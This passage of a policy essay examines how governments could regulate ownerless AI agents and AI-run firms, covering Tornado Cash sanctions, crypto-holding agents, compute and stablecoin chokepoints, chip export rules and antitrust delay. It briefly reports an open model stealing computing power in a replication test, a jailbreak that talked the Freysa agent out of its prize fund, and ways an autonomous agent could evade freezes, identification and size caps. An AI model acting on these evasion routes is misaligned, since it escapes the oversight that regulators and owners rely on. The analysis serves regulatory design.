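An agent with no owner and no token holders would not be an association. A court might base its jurisdiction on the agent's American customers, but it would still need a defendant. In a 2014 essay, Bayern suggests suing the software itself wherever a court could enforce the judgment, for example by seizing the computer that holds its keys. If the agent ran an LLC, the plaintiff could sue the company instead.

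### Tornado Cash

*Van Loon* concerned Tornado Cash, software that nobody could control. It is a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Many users pay the same amount into a pool, and each can later withdraw it to a new wallet with no visible link to the old one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

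The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used its pools to launder stolen money. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash. Six users sued, and an appeals court ruled for them in November 2024.

The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett held that property is something a person can own, which implies some power to control it or keep others out. Nobody had that power over the immutable contracts. Willett rejected a lower court's comparison of the contracts to a vending machine, because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He added that the sanctions had not stopped the hackers from withdrawing their money, because the contracts kept running.

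The ruling would protect an ownerless agent less than it might seem to. An agent runs on a computer that somebody owns and can switch off. Its coins are property too, since whoever has the key can spend them or refuse to. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the court's reasoning would probably not cover a DAO that keeps some control over its software. For the same reason, laws that require DAOs to keep their contracts upgradable could bring those contracts back within the Treasury's power, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*.

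The sanctions law might fail against an agent for a different reason. It applies to the property of foreigners, and an agent without an owner may have no foreigner connected to it. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, so that question is also open for agents.

Other laws can be enforced without an owner to sue. In a civil forfeiture case, the US government sues the property itself. In October 2025 it sued about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, which it linked to a fraud network in Cambodia. But the government already held those bitcoin. A court can declare an agent's coins forfeit, but officials cannot move them without the private key.

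Prosecutors also charged Tornado Cash's developers. A Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August, a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, but could not agree on the more serious charges. Such prosecutions may deter people from releasing an ownerless agent, but they do not stop one that is already running.

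### Agents with wallets, 2024 to 2026

The best-known agent with crypto wealth is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey set up on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger created a joke token called GOAT, Truth Terminal promoted it, and admirers sent the bot some of the tokens. Within weeks its holdings were worth more than $1 million on paper. The total value of GOAT tokens passed $1 billion, then fell by more than 90%. Ayrey approved the bot's posts and looked after its wallet, and later began setting up a foundation to hold its assets.

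Other agents earned less and often lost it:

- Freysa, launched in November 2024, guarded a prize fund with orders never to give it away. People paid for each attempt to change its mind. The 482nd attempt succeeded and won about $47,000. The game's human designers had written the rules and took a share of the fees.
- aixbt, which posted comments on crypto markets, lost about $106,000 in March 2025. An intruder had broken into the control panel that its human operators used.
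- Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent built by an OpenAI employee, received about $50,000 in cryptocurrency to invest. In February 2026 it accidentally sent a stranger who had asked for a small donation its whole stock of a token named after it, worth at least $250,000 on paper.

These agents got most of their money from gifts, speculation and people trying to outwit them. Each also had a human who could have stopped it. They show that an agent can hold a wallet, but they give little evidence about whether one could support itself by selling something useful.

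The closest attempt to build Bayern's self-supporting program is Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen released in February 2026. Agents built with it pay for their own computing and shut down when their money runs out. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that such software puts more distance between AI and human feedback. He also pointed out that Automaton relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was not really independent.

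### Where an agent still depends on others

**Computing** is the tightest point of control, because an agent can't run without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on servers they control, and can close an agent's account. An agent can avoid these companies by using an open model, which will be some months behind theirs, but it must still rent or own computers.

Regulators have much less control over the computing that small agents use. Some hosts accept cryptocurrency and ask few questions, and an agent that spends $5,000 a month looks like any other customer. An agent might also steal computing power, as the open model in Anthropic's replication test did. But an agent that spent $5 billion a year would fill whole data centres, which regulators could find from their electricity use alone. More efficient models would weaken this control, because an agent could do more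 work on the same budget.

**Stablecoin issuers** can freeze an agent's savings. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to redeem it, usually for one dollar. Businesses prefer stablecoins to bitcoin because stablecoins hold a steady value, but the largest issuers can block any address. Circle blocked Tornado Cash's addresses in 2022, and Tether says it has frozen more than $3 billion. A US law passed in July 2025 requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. It takes full effect by January 2027.

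A freeze works only if somebody identifies the wallet before the money moves. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, mostly in ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. Two months later, less than 4% of the money had been frozen, although investigators could still trace more than two-thirds. An agent could also keep its savings in ether or bitcoin, but the savings could lose half their value in a bad year.

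A large fortune is also harder to hide than a small one. Willett explains that a mixer such as Tornado Cash works only if many people use it at once. If one agent supplied most of the money in a mixer, investigators could guess that it was behind most of the withdrawals.

**Exchanges** convert cryptocurrency into money in a bank, and most large economies require them to identify their customers. An agent that wants to buy land, power stations or large numbers of chips would probably need an exchange, because few sellers of these accept cryptocurrency. Exchanges are therefore a fairly strong check on growth in the physical economy, though the check would weaken if more suppliers took stablecoins directly or if the agent paid someone to open an account for it.

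**App stores and web hosts** can cut an agent off from the public. Chainalysis estimated that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the 30 days after the 2022 sanctions, even though its contracts never stopped working. Its website had gone offline, and Americans risked punishment for using the service. An agent that sells to consumers could lose business in the same way. One that sells data or software to other agents wouldn't need an app store or a website, so this check may weaken as agents do more of the buying.

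**Human contractors** do the physical work, and courts can fine or jail them. But a person who restocks a vending machine may not know that the customer is an ownerless agent. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, already lets agents hire people for errands. The authorities could make it a crime to knowingly work for an unregistered agent, which would deter construction companies and law firms more than someone paid $20 to collect a parcel. Capable robots would reduce the need for contractors, though the agent would still have to get the robots from a manufacturer and keep them on somebody's land.

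## Can agents avoid the rules by moving to another country?

An AI-run firm can quickly move its registration and software abroad, but not its data centres, land or customers. A country can therefore regulate a foreign firm that sells there or needs something the country controls, but it has little power over other foreign firms.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a weaker rule applies. Software makes this easier because a firm's registration, computing and customers can all be in different countries. An AI-run tutoring firm could register in Wyoming, run its agents in Malaysia and teach children in Germany.

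A very large open model takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in less than 15 minutes. A carmaker leaving a country must spend years building another factory and training its workers.

The hardware that agents run on is much harder to move. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build and needs a connection to the power grid. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

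A firm that rents its computers can leave when the contract ends, but one that has spent $10 billion on its own data centres is stuck with them. The economist Raymond Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. A government offers generous terms to attract a mine or a factory, then gains bargaining power once the investor has spent the money. A country that attracts data centres with lax rules might tighten them later, unless it has promised not to in a treaty.

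### LoPucki's argument about company registration

LoPucki argued in 2018 that competition between governments would make it virtually impossible to regulate algorithmic entities, meaning companies with no human in control. Governments earn fees by registering companies, and Delaware gets roughly a quarter of its general revenue this way. If a state banned algorithmic control, anyone who wanted such a company would register it elsewhere, and the state would lose their fees.

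AI agents may be able to avoid the rules if just one US state permits autonomous companies. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US states generally accept the law of the place where a company is registered on who may run it. Bayern and LoPucki disagree about much else, but both expect other states to recognise an autonomous company if a single state allows it.

The European Union has a similar rule. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had registered a company in Britain, which, unlike Denmark, required no minimum capital, although they planned to do all the company's business in Denmark. The EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's branch.

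LoPucki also tested how closely Delaware checks its companies, using a corporation with no directors. The corporation's 2016 annual report named none, but Delaware accepted the payment and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. Of eight foreign jurisdictions LoPucki examined, only Switzerland and China seemed to require a human with real independence from the owners. In the others, an algorithm could hire people to fill the required posts and tell them what to do.

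LoPucki thinks governments would have to regulate the design of the most capable AI systems, ban algorithms from controlling companies, make every company disclose its beneficial owners, and trace money across borders in real time. LoPucki sees little hope for any of these changes, and cites a forecast that an earlier ownership-disclosure bill in Congress had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025. Competition between states can't explain the exemption, because the federal law applied in all of them.

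In *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, Blaszczyk replies that the special company laws for DAOs have not started a race to weaker rules, because ordinary LLC law was already as lax. This may be right about DAOs, but it is not very reassuring, because LoPucki's complaint is mainly about ordinary company law.

State legislatures have also been more willing to act than LoPucki expected. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine that have introduced or passed measures denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted such laws, and Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2. But a company can follow an AI's decisions even if the AI is not a legal person.

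An Ohio bill would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). A firm could still try to avoid the ban by registering in another state, if Ohio kept applying that state's law to the firm's management.

LoPucki concedes that a government can seize assets within its borders and set conditions for doing business there, wherever a company is registered. The strongest reply is that a licence, tax or size cap could therefore apply to every company that makes sales or owns property in the country. The old state limits on capital failed partly because they applied only to companies that the state had chartered.

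LoPucki's argument is more damaging to aggregation rules, because ten companies might each obey a size cap in Germany while another country's law hid that they had the same owner.

### How one country's law reaches abroad

Under the effects doctrine, a country applies its law to conduct abroad that causes harm at home. The 1945 *Alcoa* ruling is a leading example. Foreign aluminium producers had agreed through a Swiss company to limit their output, and the court held that US law covered the agreement because the producers intended it to affect US imports and it did. EU courts have accepted a similar test for cartels and mergers.

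A court still needs a way to enforce its decision. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it close to €100 million in total, but it has no office in the EU and is not known to have paid. Other governments may also resist enforcement. For example, a 1980 British law lets British businesses recover part of the extra damages that US courts award in antitrust cases.

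Governments can avoid some of these problems by making compliance a condition of entering their market. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative there. A similar law could bar any AI-run firm from selling in the EU unless it disclosed its worldwide assets and kept them below a cap.

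The firm would comply with the cap only if the market were worth more than the growth it had to give up. If it earned $2 billion a year in the EU and the cap would cost it $3 billion a year worldwide, it would do better to leave. If the United States imposed the same cap and the firm earned another $4 billion a year there, it would do better to accept the cap and stay in both markets.

A firm that sells only to other AI-run firms in one permissive country would not need access to either market, so closing those markets to it would not restrain it. But it would still need chips, so governments that control the supply of chips could restrain it.

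### The US rule on remote access to chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries because U.S. export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of these controls, decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

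A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

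According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach it. At $3 an hour per chip, renting that many would cost about $20 million a year, so the rule does not affect small users.

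The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one large service among several buildings. But ten unconnected operators could each rent 500 H200 chips to the same Chinese company without any of them reaching the threshold, as long as they had no other such customers.

Under this rule, foreign data centres that already provide this much computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can use this threat to influence an operator in Malaysia, for example, even if it owns nothing that an American court could seize, because it will probably want the next generation of chips.

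A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because coverage depends on the ultimate parent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS guidance in May had confirmed the same approach for exports of the chips themselves. The new rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying US companies.

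Such restrictions can slow a developer down. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

A government could use the same method to enforce a size cap or registration. Chip exporters would need a licence to supply any data centre that sold large amounts of computing power to unregistered agents or to firms above the cap. But if two companies own each other, as in one of Bayern's methods, there may be no ultimate parent to find. The exporter must also know who will use the chips, so data centres would need know-your-agent checks on their customers.

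Controlling chips does not give a government control over software. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule formally removed an export-control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government had already said in 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule that created the category. Chip controls also give other countries a reason to develop their own chips.

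Governments also trade such controls for other things they want. In September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to any company in which they owned at least half. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), the United States suspended this change for a year in return for China suspending new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics need. In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began considering applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them.

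### Basel, the Financial Action Task Force and the minimum tax

If countries agreed on common minimum rules, firms would gain less by moving. Governments have tried this for bank capital, money laundering and company tax, with mixed results.

The first Basel accord, of 1988, set a minimum capital requirement of 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. No treaty or court backed it. But the United States and Britain had agreed on a common standard the year before, and Japanese and other foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet that standard to do business in New York and London. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord.

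Banks got around the accord by changing their business to suit its definitions. It required no capital against promises to lend that lasted a year or less, so banks sold 364-day promises. They also moved loans into separate entities that the accord barely covered. Countries have delayed later versions to protect their own banks. In 2025 the European Commission postponed new rules on trading risk until 2027 because the United States and Britain were not yet applying them.

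The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks treat payments to and from those countries as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being put on the less severe "grey list" reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output. The risk of being listed gives governments a strong reason to pass the laws the Task Force wants.

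However, countries often pass laws without enforcing them effectively. In 2022 the Task Force reported that 52% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on identifying the owners of companies, but only 9% were effective in practice. Powerful countries also face less pressure. LoPucki notes that the Task Force called US measures against the misuse of companies inadequate in 2016 but has never listed the United States.

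The Task Force's method also relies on each government being able to find a business to regulate. *The Anti-Money Laundering Challenge* (Volovelsky and Agon, 2026) reports that about 50,000 DAOs control over $30 billion and that their members can take part from anywhere. Pressuring one country does little if the organisation has no office or manager there.

The global minimum tax lets other countries collect tax that a haven does not. More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, its parent's country can collect the missing $10 million. If the parent's country does not, other countries where the company operates can. A tax haven therefore gains little by undercutting the minimum.

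From 2033, a company can exclude from the minimum tax profit in a country equal to 5% of its payroll and 5% of the value of its buildings and equipment there. Suppose an AI-run firm with no staff had $1 billion of data centres in a country with no profit tax and earned $100 million there. It could exclude $50 million and would owe $7.5 million, or 7.5% of its profit, which is half the headline rate. Countries can also collect the tax and return some of it as subsidies.

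The largest gap in the global minimum tax is the result of a political decision in January 2026, when the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from two of its rules. Those rules let other countries collect the shortfall when a group's profits are taxed below the minimum. In 2025 Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied one of the rules to American companies. The exempt groups still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its own borders, and the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. Since most leading AI companies are American, a size cap with a similar exemption would miss many of the firms it was meant for.

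Without such an exemption, the minimum tax would be the best of these models for a size cap. If an AI-run firm's home country refused to apply the cap, every country where the firm made sales could tax the excess in proportion to its sales there. The home country would then gain less by sheltering the firm. The taxing countries would still need the firm's worldwide accounts and a common definition of size. The firm would try to exploit that definition, as banks exploited the Basel risk weights.

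### International AI rules in late 2026

No international agreement on AI yet limits the size of AI-run firms or requires agents to have a licence. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

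Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Governments have not agreed on what such a framework would contain.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The proposal does not include a licensing system, though independent checks could one day support one. It also lacks a backstop like the minimum tax's for countries that stay out.

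## Can enforcement keep pace with AI-run firms?

An ordinary antitrust case is too slow to restrain a firm that doubles in size every year. Some regulators can act within days, but only where the law requires a firm to stop before it can contest the order. No AI-run firm has yet shown sustained growth at that rate, so the problem is still hypothetical.

### How much a firm can grow during a case

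If a firm doubles every *d* months, then during a case that lasts *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

The US government's case against Google over its search engine took about 58 months, from the complaint in October 2020 to the remedy in September 2025. In that time, a firm that doubled every 12 months would grow about 29-fold, and one that doubled every six months about 800-fold. The delay matters much less with ordinary firms, because a firm that grew by 10% a year would become only 1.6 times as large.

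Other large cases have taken about as long or much longer. The durations in the table run from the complaint (in the EU case, from the start of formal proceedings) to the remedy or the end of the case. The EU figure includes appeals.

| Case | Months | Outcome | Growth of a firm that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, advertising technology (US, 2023–2026) | 44 | Rules on conduct | 13-fold |
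| Microsoft (US, 1998–2002) | 53 | Rules on conduct | 21-fold |
| Google, search (US, 2020–2025) | 58 | Rules on conduct | 29-fold |
| Meta (US, 2020–2025) | 59 | Government lost | 30-fold |
| AT&T (US, 1974–1984) | 109 | Break-up | 540-fold |
| IBM (US, 1969–1982) | 156 | Government dropped the case | 8,200-fold |
| Google, shopping search (EU, 2010–2024) | 165 | Fine and rules on conduct | 14,000-fold |

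The largest figures are unrealistic, because a firm would run out of customers long before it had doubled 13 times. But the table leaves out some of the delay. The Justice Department began investigating Google in 2019, and the search case has not ended. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing on their appeals as early as 9 December 2026. They were also still arguing about how to carry out the remedy, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

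A firm can use what it gained during the case to protect its position afterwards. State authorities want the appeals court to stop Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones. Otherwise, they argue in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges found that Google had broken the law and neither broke it up. (Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.)

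Sometimes the market changes before an antitrust case ends. The Federal Trade Commission had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, and in November 2025 a judge ruled that it had not, because Meta was by then competing with TikTok. If rivals catch up while a case is running, the delay may prevent an unnecessary remedy.

### How fast AI companies are growing

The leading AI companies have at times grown faster than the firms in these examples. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 1,127% more than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its revenue doubled about every 3.3 months. At that pace, it would exceed world economic output in about three years, so the pace cannot last as long as the Google case did.

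Anthropic's revenue growth is already slowing. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, doubling about every two months. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) reports that it was $81 billion by November, a doubling time of six or seven months. Anthropic told investors that it did not expect growth to continue at comparable rates.

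OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing for now, without regulatory intervention. Its annualised revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Insiders said that customers were not spending more and were disappointed by the company's newest model (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

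Both companies sell AI and have human managers, so they are not AI-run firms. They also have not grown by reinvesting profits. Anthropic made a profit in only one of its last seven quarters and paid for much of its expansion with investors' money. Existing AI-run businesses are tiny, and the café in Stockholm and the shop in San Francisco were losing money when journalists last reported on them.

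### Who has to wait

Google kept running its search business much as before during the 58 months, so the delay did it little harm. Merging firms instead have to wait before completing a large deal, usually for 30 days after they notify the US authorities. If officials ask for more information, the wait continues until 30 days after the firms supply it.

The wait for merger approval can end a deal without an authority having to win in court. In September 2022, Adobe agreed to buy Figma, a rival design company, for $20 billion. It gave up fifteen months later because it saw no clear way to get approval in the European Union and Britain, and it had gained nothing from Figma in the meantime. But a firm that grows without mergers doesn't face this wait.

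Rules on appeals also determine whether a firm must comply while its case is in court. Google had to obey the EU's 2017 order on shopping search within 90 days, even though its appeals lasted until 2024. Germany's no-fault power, section 32f, is weaker in this respect. The Bundeskartellamt's *Sector inquiries and remedies* explains that a full proceeding will probably take several years and that an appeal suspends the remedy, so a firm could keep growing until the last court had ruled. A legislature could prevent much of the harm from delay by keeping remedies in force during appeals, even if officials and judges worked no faster.

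### Interim measures against Broadcom and Meta

An interim measure is a temporary order that applies while an authority investigates. The European Commission can impose one if a firm appears to have broken competition law and waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm. In October 2019, the Commission issued its first such order in 18 years, requiring the chipmaker Broadcom to stop enforcing exclusivity terms in its contracts with six customers. It had opened the investigation less than four months earlier.

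The Commission did so again in its dispute with Meta over AI assistants. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that barred rival general-purpose assistants from the WhatsApp service that businesses use to reach customers. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy about ten weeks later.

The EU took longer. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports that officials sent formal objections in February 2026, after which Meta let its rivals back in for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban, so it sent further objections in April. A hearing followed on 5 May, according to PPC Land (2026), and on 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. If Meta disobeyed, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover and add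 daily penalties.

The order came almost eight months after Meta changed its policy. A firm that doubled every six months would have grown about 2.5-fold in that time, far less than 800-fold. Meta said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *The EU just ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back*. The main investigation has no legal deadline, but Meta must keep WhatsApp open to rivals until the investigation ends.

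Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls interim measures one of the Commission's most powerful tools, though historically underused. But they require an apparent breach of the law, so they would not stop organic growth.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

California took less than a week to restrict Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

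Waymo may still drive on city streets. To return to freeways, it must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV has not said how long its review will take, so Waymo has an incentive to supply the evidence quickly.

The DMV could act fast because Waymo needs a DMV permit to operate. Officials did not have to prove in court that the company had broken a law. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that officials may revoke a permit if they find an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, a term the regulations do not define. The government order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 also took effect before any court reviewed it.

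Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it seldom did. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the case of Cruise, another driverless-taxi company. After several of its cars blocked roads and one hit a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet but did not shut the company down. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV then claimed that Cruise had misrepresented the crash and took away its driverless permits, which the company never got back.

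Officials can now choose milder restrictions, including limits on speed, location, weather and fleet size, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each car runs a copy of the same software, so a limit on fleet size is much like a cap on the number of running copies of an agent. California can already impose such a cap on one kind of AI, though only for safety reasons.

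Acting quickly did not solve the problem. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May because of the same trouble with construction zones, and had reported more than a dozen such incidents to federal regulators. After it resumed the rides later in the year, its cars drove into a construction zone again. Most AI-run firms would also be harder to stop than Waymo, because a business that sells software or advice often needs no permit that a regulator could suspend.

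### Rules that act automatically

Stock exchanges have rules that halt trading without an official's decision. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. After the flash crash of 2010, exchanges also began to pause trading in individual shares for five minutes when their prices moved too far too fast.

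Automatic rules can backfire. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder for investors to value the funds. A market-wide halt that China introduced in January 2016 closed the market on two of the first four trading days. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the halt could stop them. Regulators abandoned the rule that week.

A 1991 US law automatically limits a bank's growth when its capital falls below a set level. The bank must generally stop adding assets and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its capital drops to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2011 that these limits had often taken effect too late in the financial crisis, because a bank's reported capital falls only after its loans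 have gone bad.

A similar rule for AI-run firms could apply to any firm with more than $1 billion in revenue whose use of computing power had doubled within a year. It could not add more computing power until a regulator had reviewed the firm. Regulators would need up-to-date figures, because a firm that doubles its use every six months increases it by 41% between quarterly reports, but by only 12% in a month. Cloud companies could use their meters to report usage every month or even every day.

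A firm could avoid the review by doubling every 13 months instead of every 12, and after 58 months it would still be 22 times its original size. It could also split into several companies, unless an aggregation rule counted them together. The rule would therefore also need a fixed cap on size. The rule would apply to many successful companies that were doing no harm, so a legislature might prefer a trigger that only starts a review and lets the regulator decide whether to freeze the firm's growth.

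### Regulators that use AI

Regulators have struggled to follow automated markets. The two US agencies that investigated the 2010 flash crash took almost five months to publish an explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission has since built a system that collects about a billion trading records a day. Spain's competition authority uses machine learning to look for suspicious bids on public contracts, and Britain's has tested a similar tool.

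These tools help officials find suspects, but a case still has to go through the courts. The Google search case took 58 months. About 35 of those passed before the trial began, and the two sides spent much of that time exchanging documents and questioning witnesses. If AI had cut those 35 months to six, the case would have taken 29 months, half the actual time. A firm that doubled in size every six months would then have grown about 29-fold during the case instead of 800-fold, and one that doubled every year would have grown about fivefold instead of 29-fold.

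The remaining months went mainly on hearings and the judge's decisions, which are harder to speed up. The firm would have AI too, and could use it to file more motions and objections. Crane expects technology to help monopolists more than the authorities that pursue them. He gives little evidence for this, and he does not weigh the authorities' power to order a firm to hand over its data, which the firm does not have over its competitors.

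### Mistakes and fair hearings

Courts are slow partly because they give each side time to answer. In the Microsoft case, a judge ordered a break-up in June 2000, only 25 months after the complaint. An appeals court overturned the order a year later, partly because the judge had not held a hearing on the remedy. Careful investigations can also go wrong. The European Commission investigated Intel for years before fining it €1.06 billion in 2009, and an EU court annulled the fine in 2022.

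A mistaken restriction can also harm the public. Waymo calculates that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that held on freeways, the DMV's ban would put passengers who switched to human-driven cars in more danger. But the figure is the company's own and covers all its driverless trips, so it may not apply to freeways.

Suppose that stopping a harmless firm costs the public $10 million a month and leaving a dangerous one alone costs $90 million. Stopping a firm is then worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that it is dangerous. The harm from a fast-growing firm may rise every month, which would justify acting on weaker evidence.

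US constitutional law allows officials to act before a hearing in some cases if one follows promptly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

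Lawmakers could give AI-run firms the same protection. A regulator might freeze a firm's growth for 60 days. The freeze would then end unless the regulator had justified it to a court. A firm that was wrongly frozen could keep serving its existing customers and would lose about two months of growth. This would harm the firm much less than closing it, and would protect it better than a ban with no end date and an undefined standard of risk.

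### What else slows the firms down

Crane thinks antitrust will survive for a generation or more, partly because of what he calls latency, the lag between a technology's arrival and its widespread use in business. Companies tend to use a new technology for single tasks at first and reorganise around it only later. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that US factories did not get half their mechanical power from electric motors until around 1920, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

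Latency slows established companies more than new ones. An AI-run firm would have no old factory or staff to reorganise, but it might still have to wait for customers and suppliers to change.

It would also need computers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing power. The company made an operating loss in the third quarter, partly because it had to pay more for short-term capacity. Building more capacity takes time and electricity. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres' electricity use would roughly double by 2030. If a firm's share of the total stayed the same, its electricity supply would only about double during a case as long as Google's.

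More efficient software could undo much of this limit's effect, just as it would weaken a fixed cap on computing power. But the firm would still have to find customers for the extra work, which OpenAI has recently found difficult.

Regulators have a chance to act early when a firm wants to build a large data centre, because it usually has to apply for building permits and a grid connection. A regulator could hold up the project at that point while it reviews the firm's growth. But some firms build first. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI filled an empty factory in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, by its own account. It powered them partly with gas turbines it called temporary and exempt from permits, and the county did not issue a permit for any of them until July 2025.

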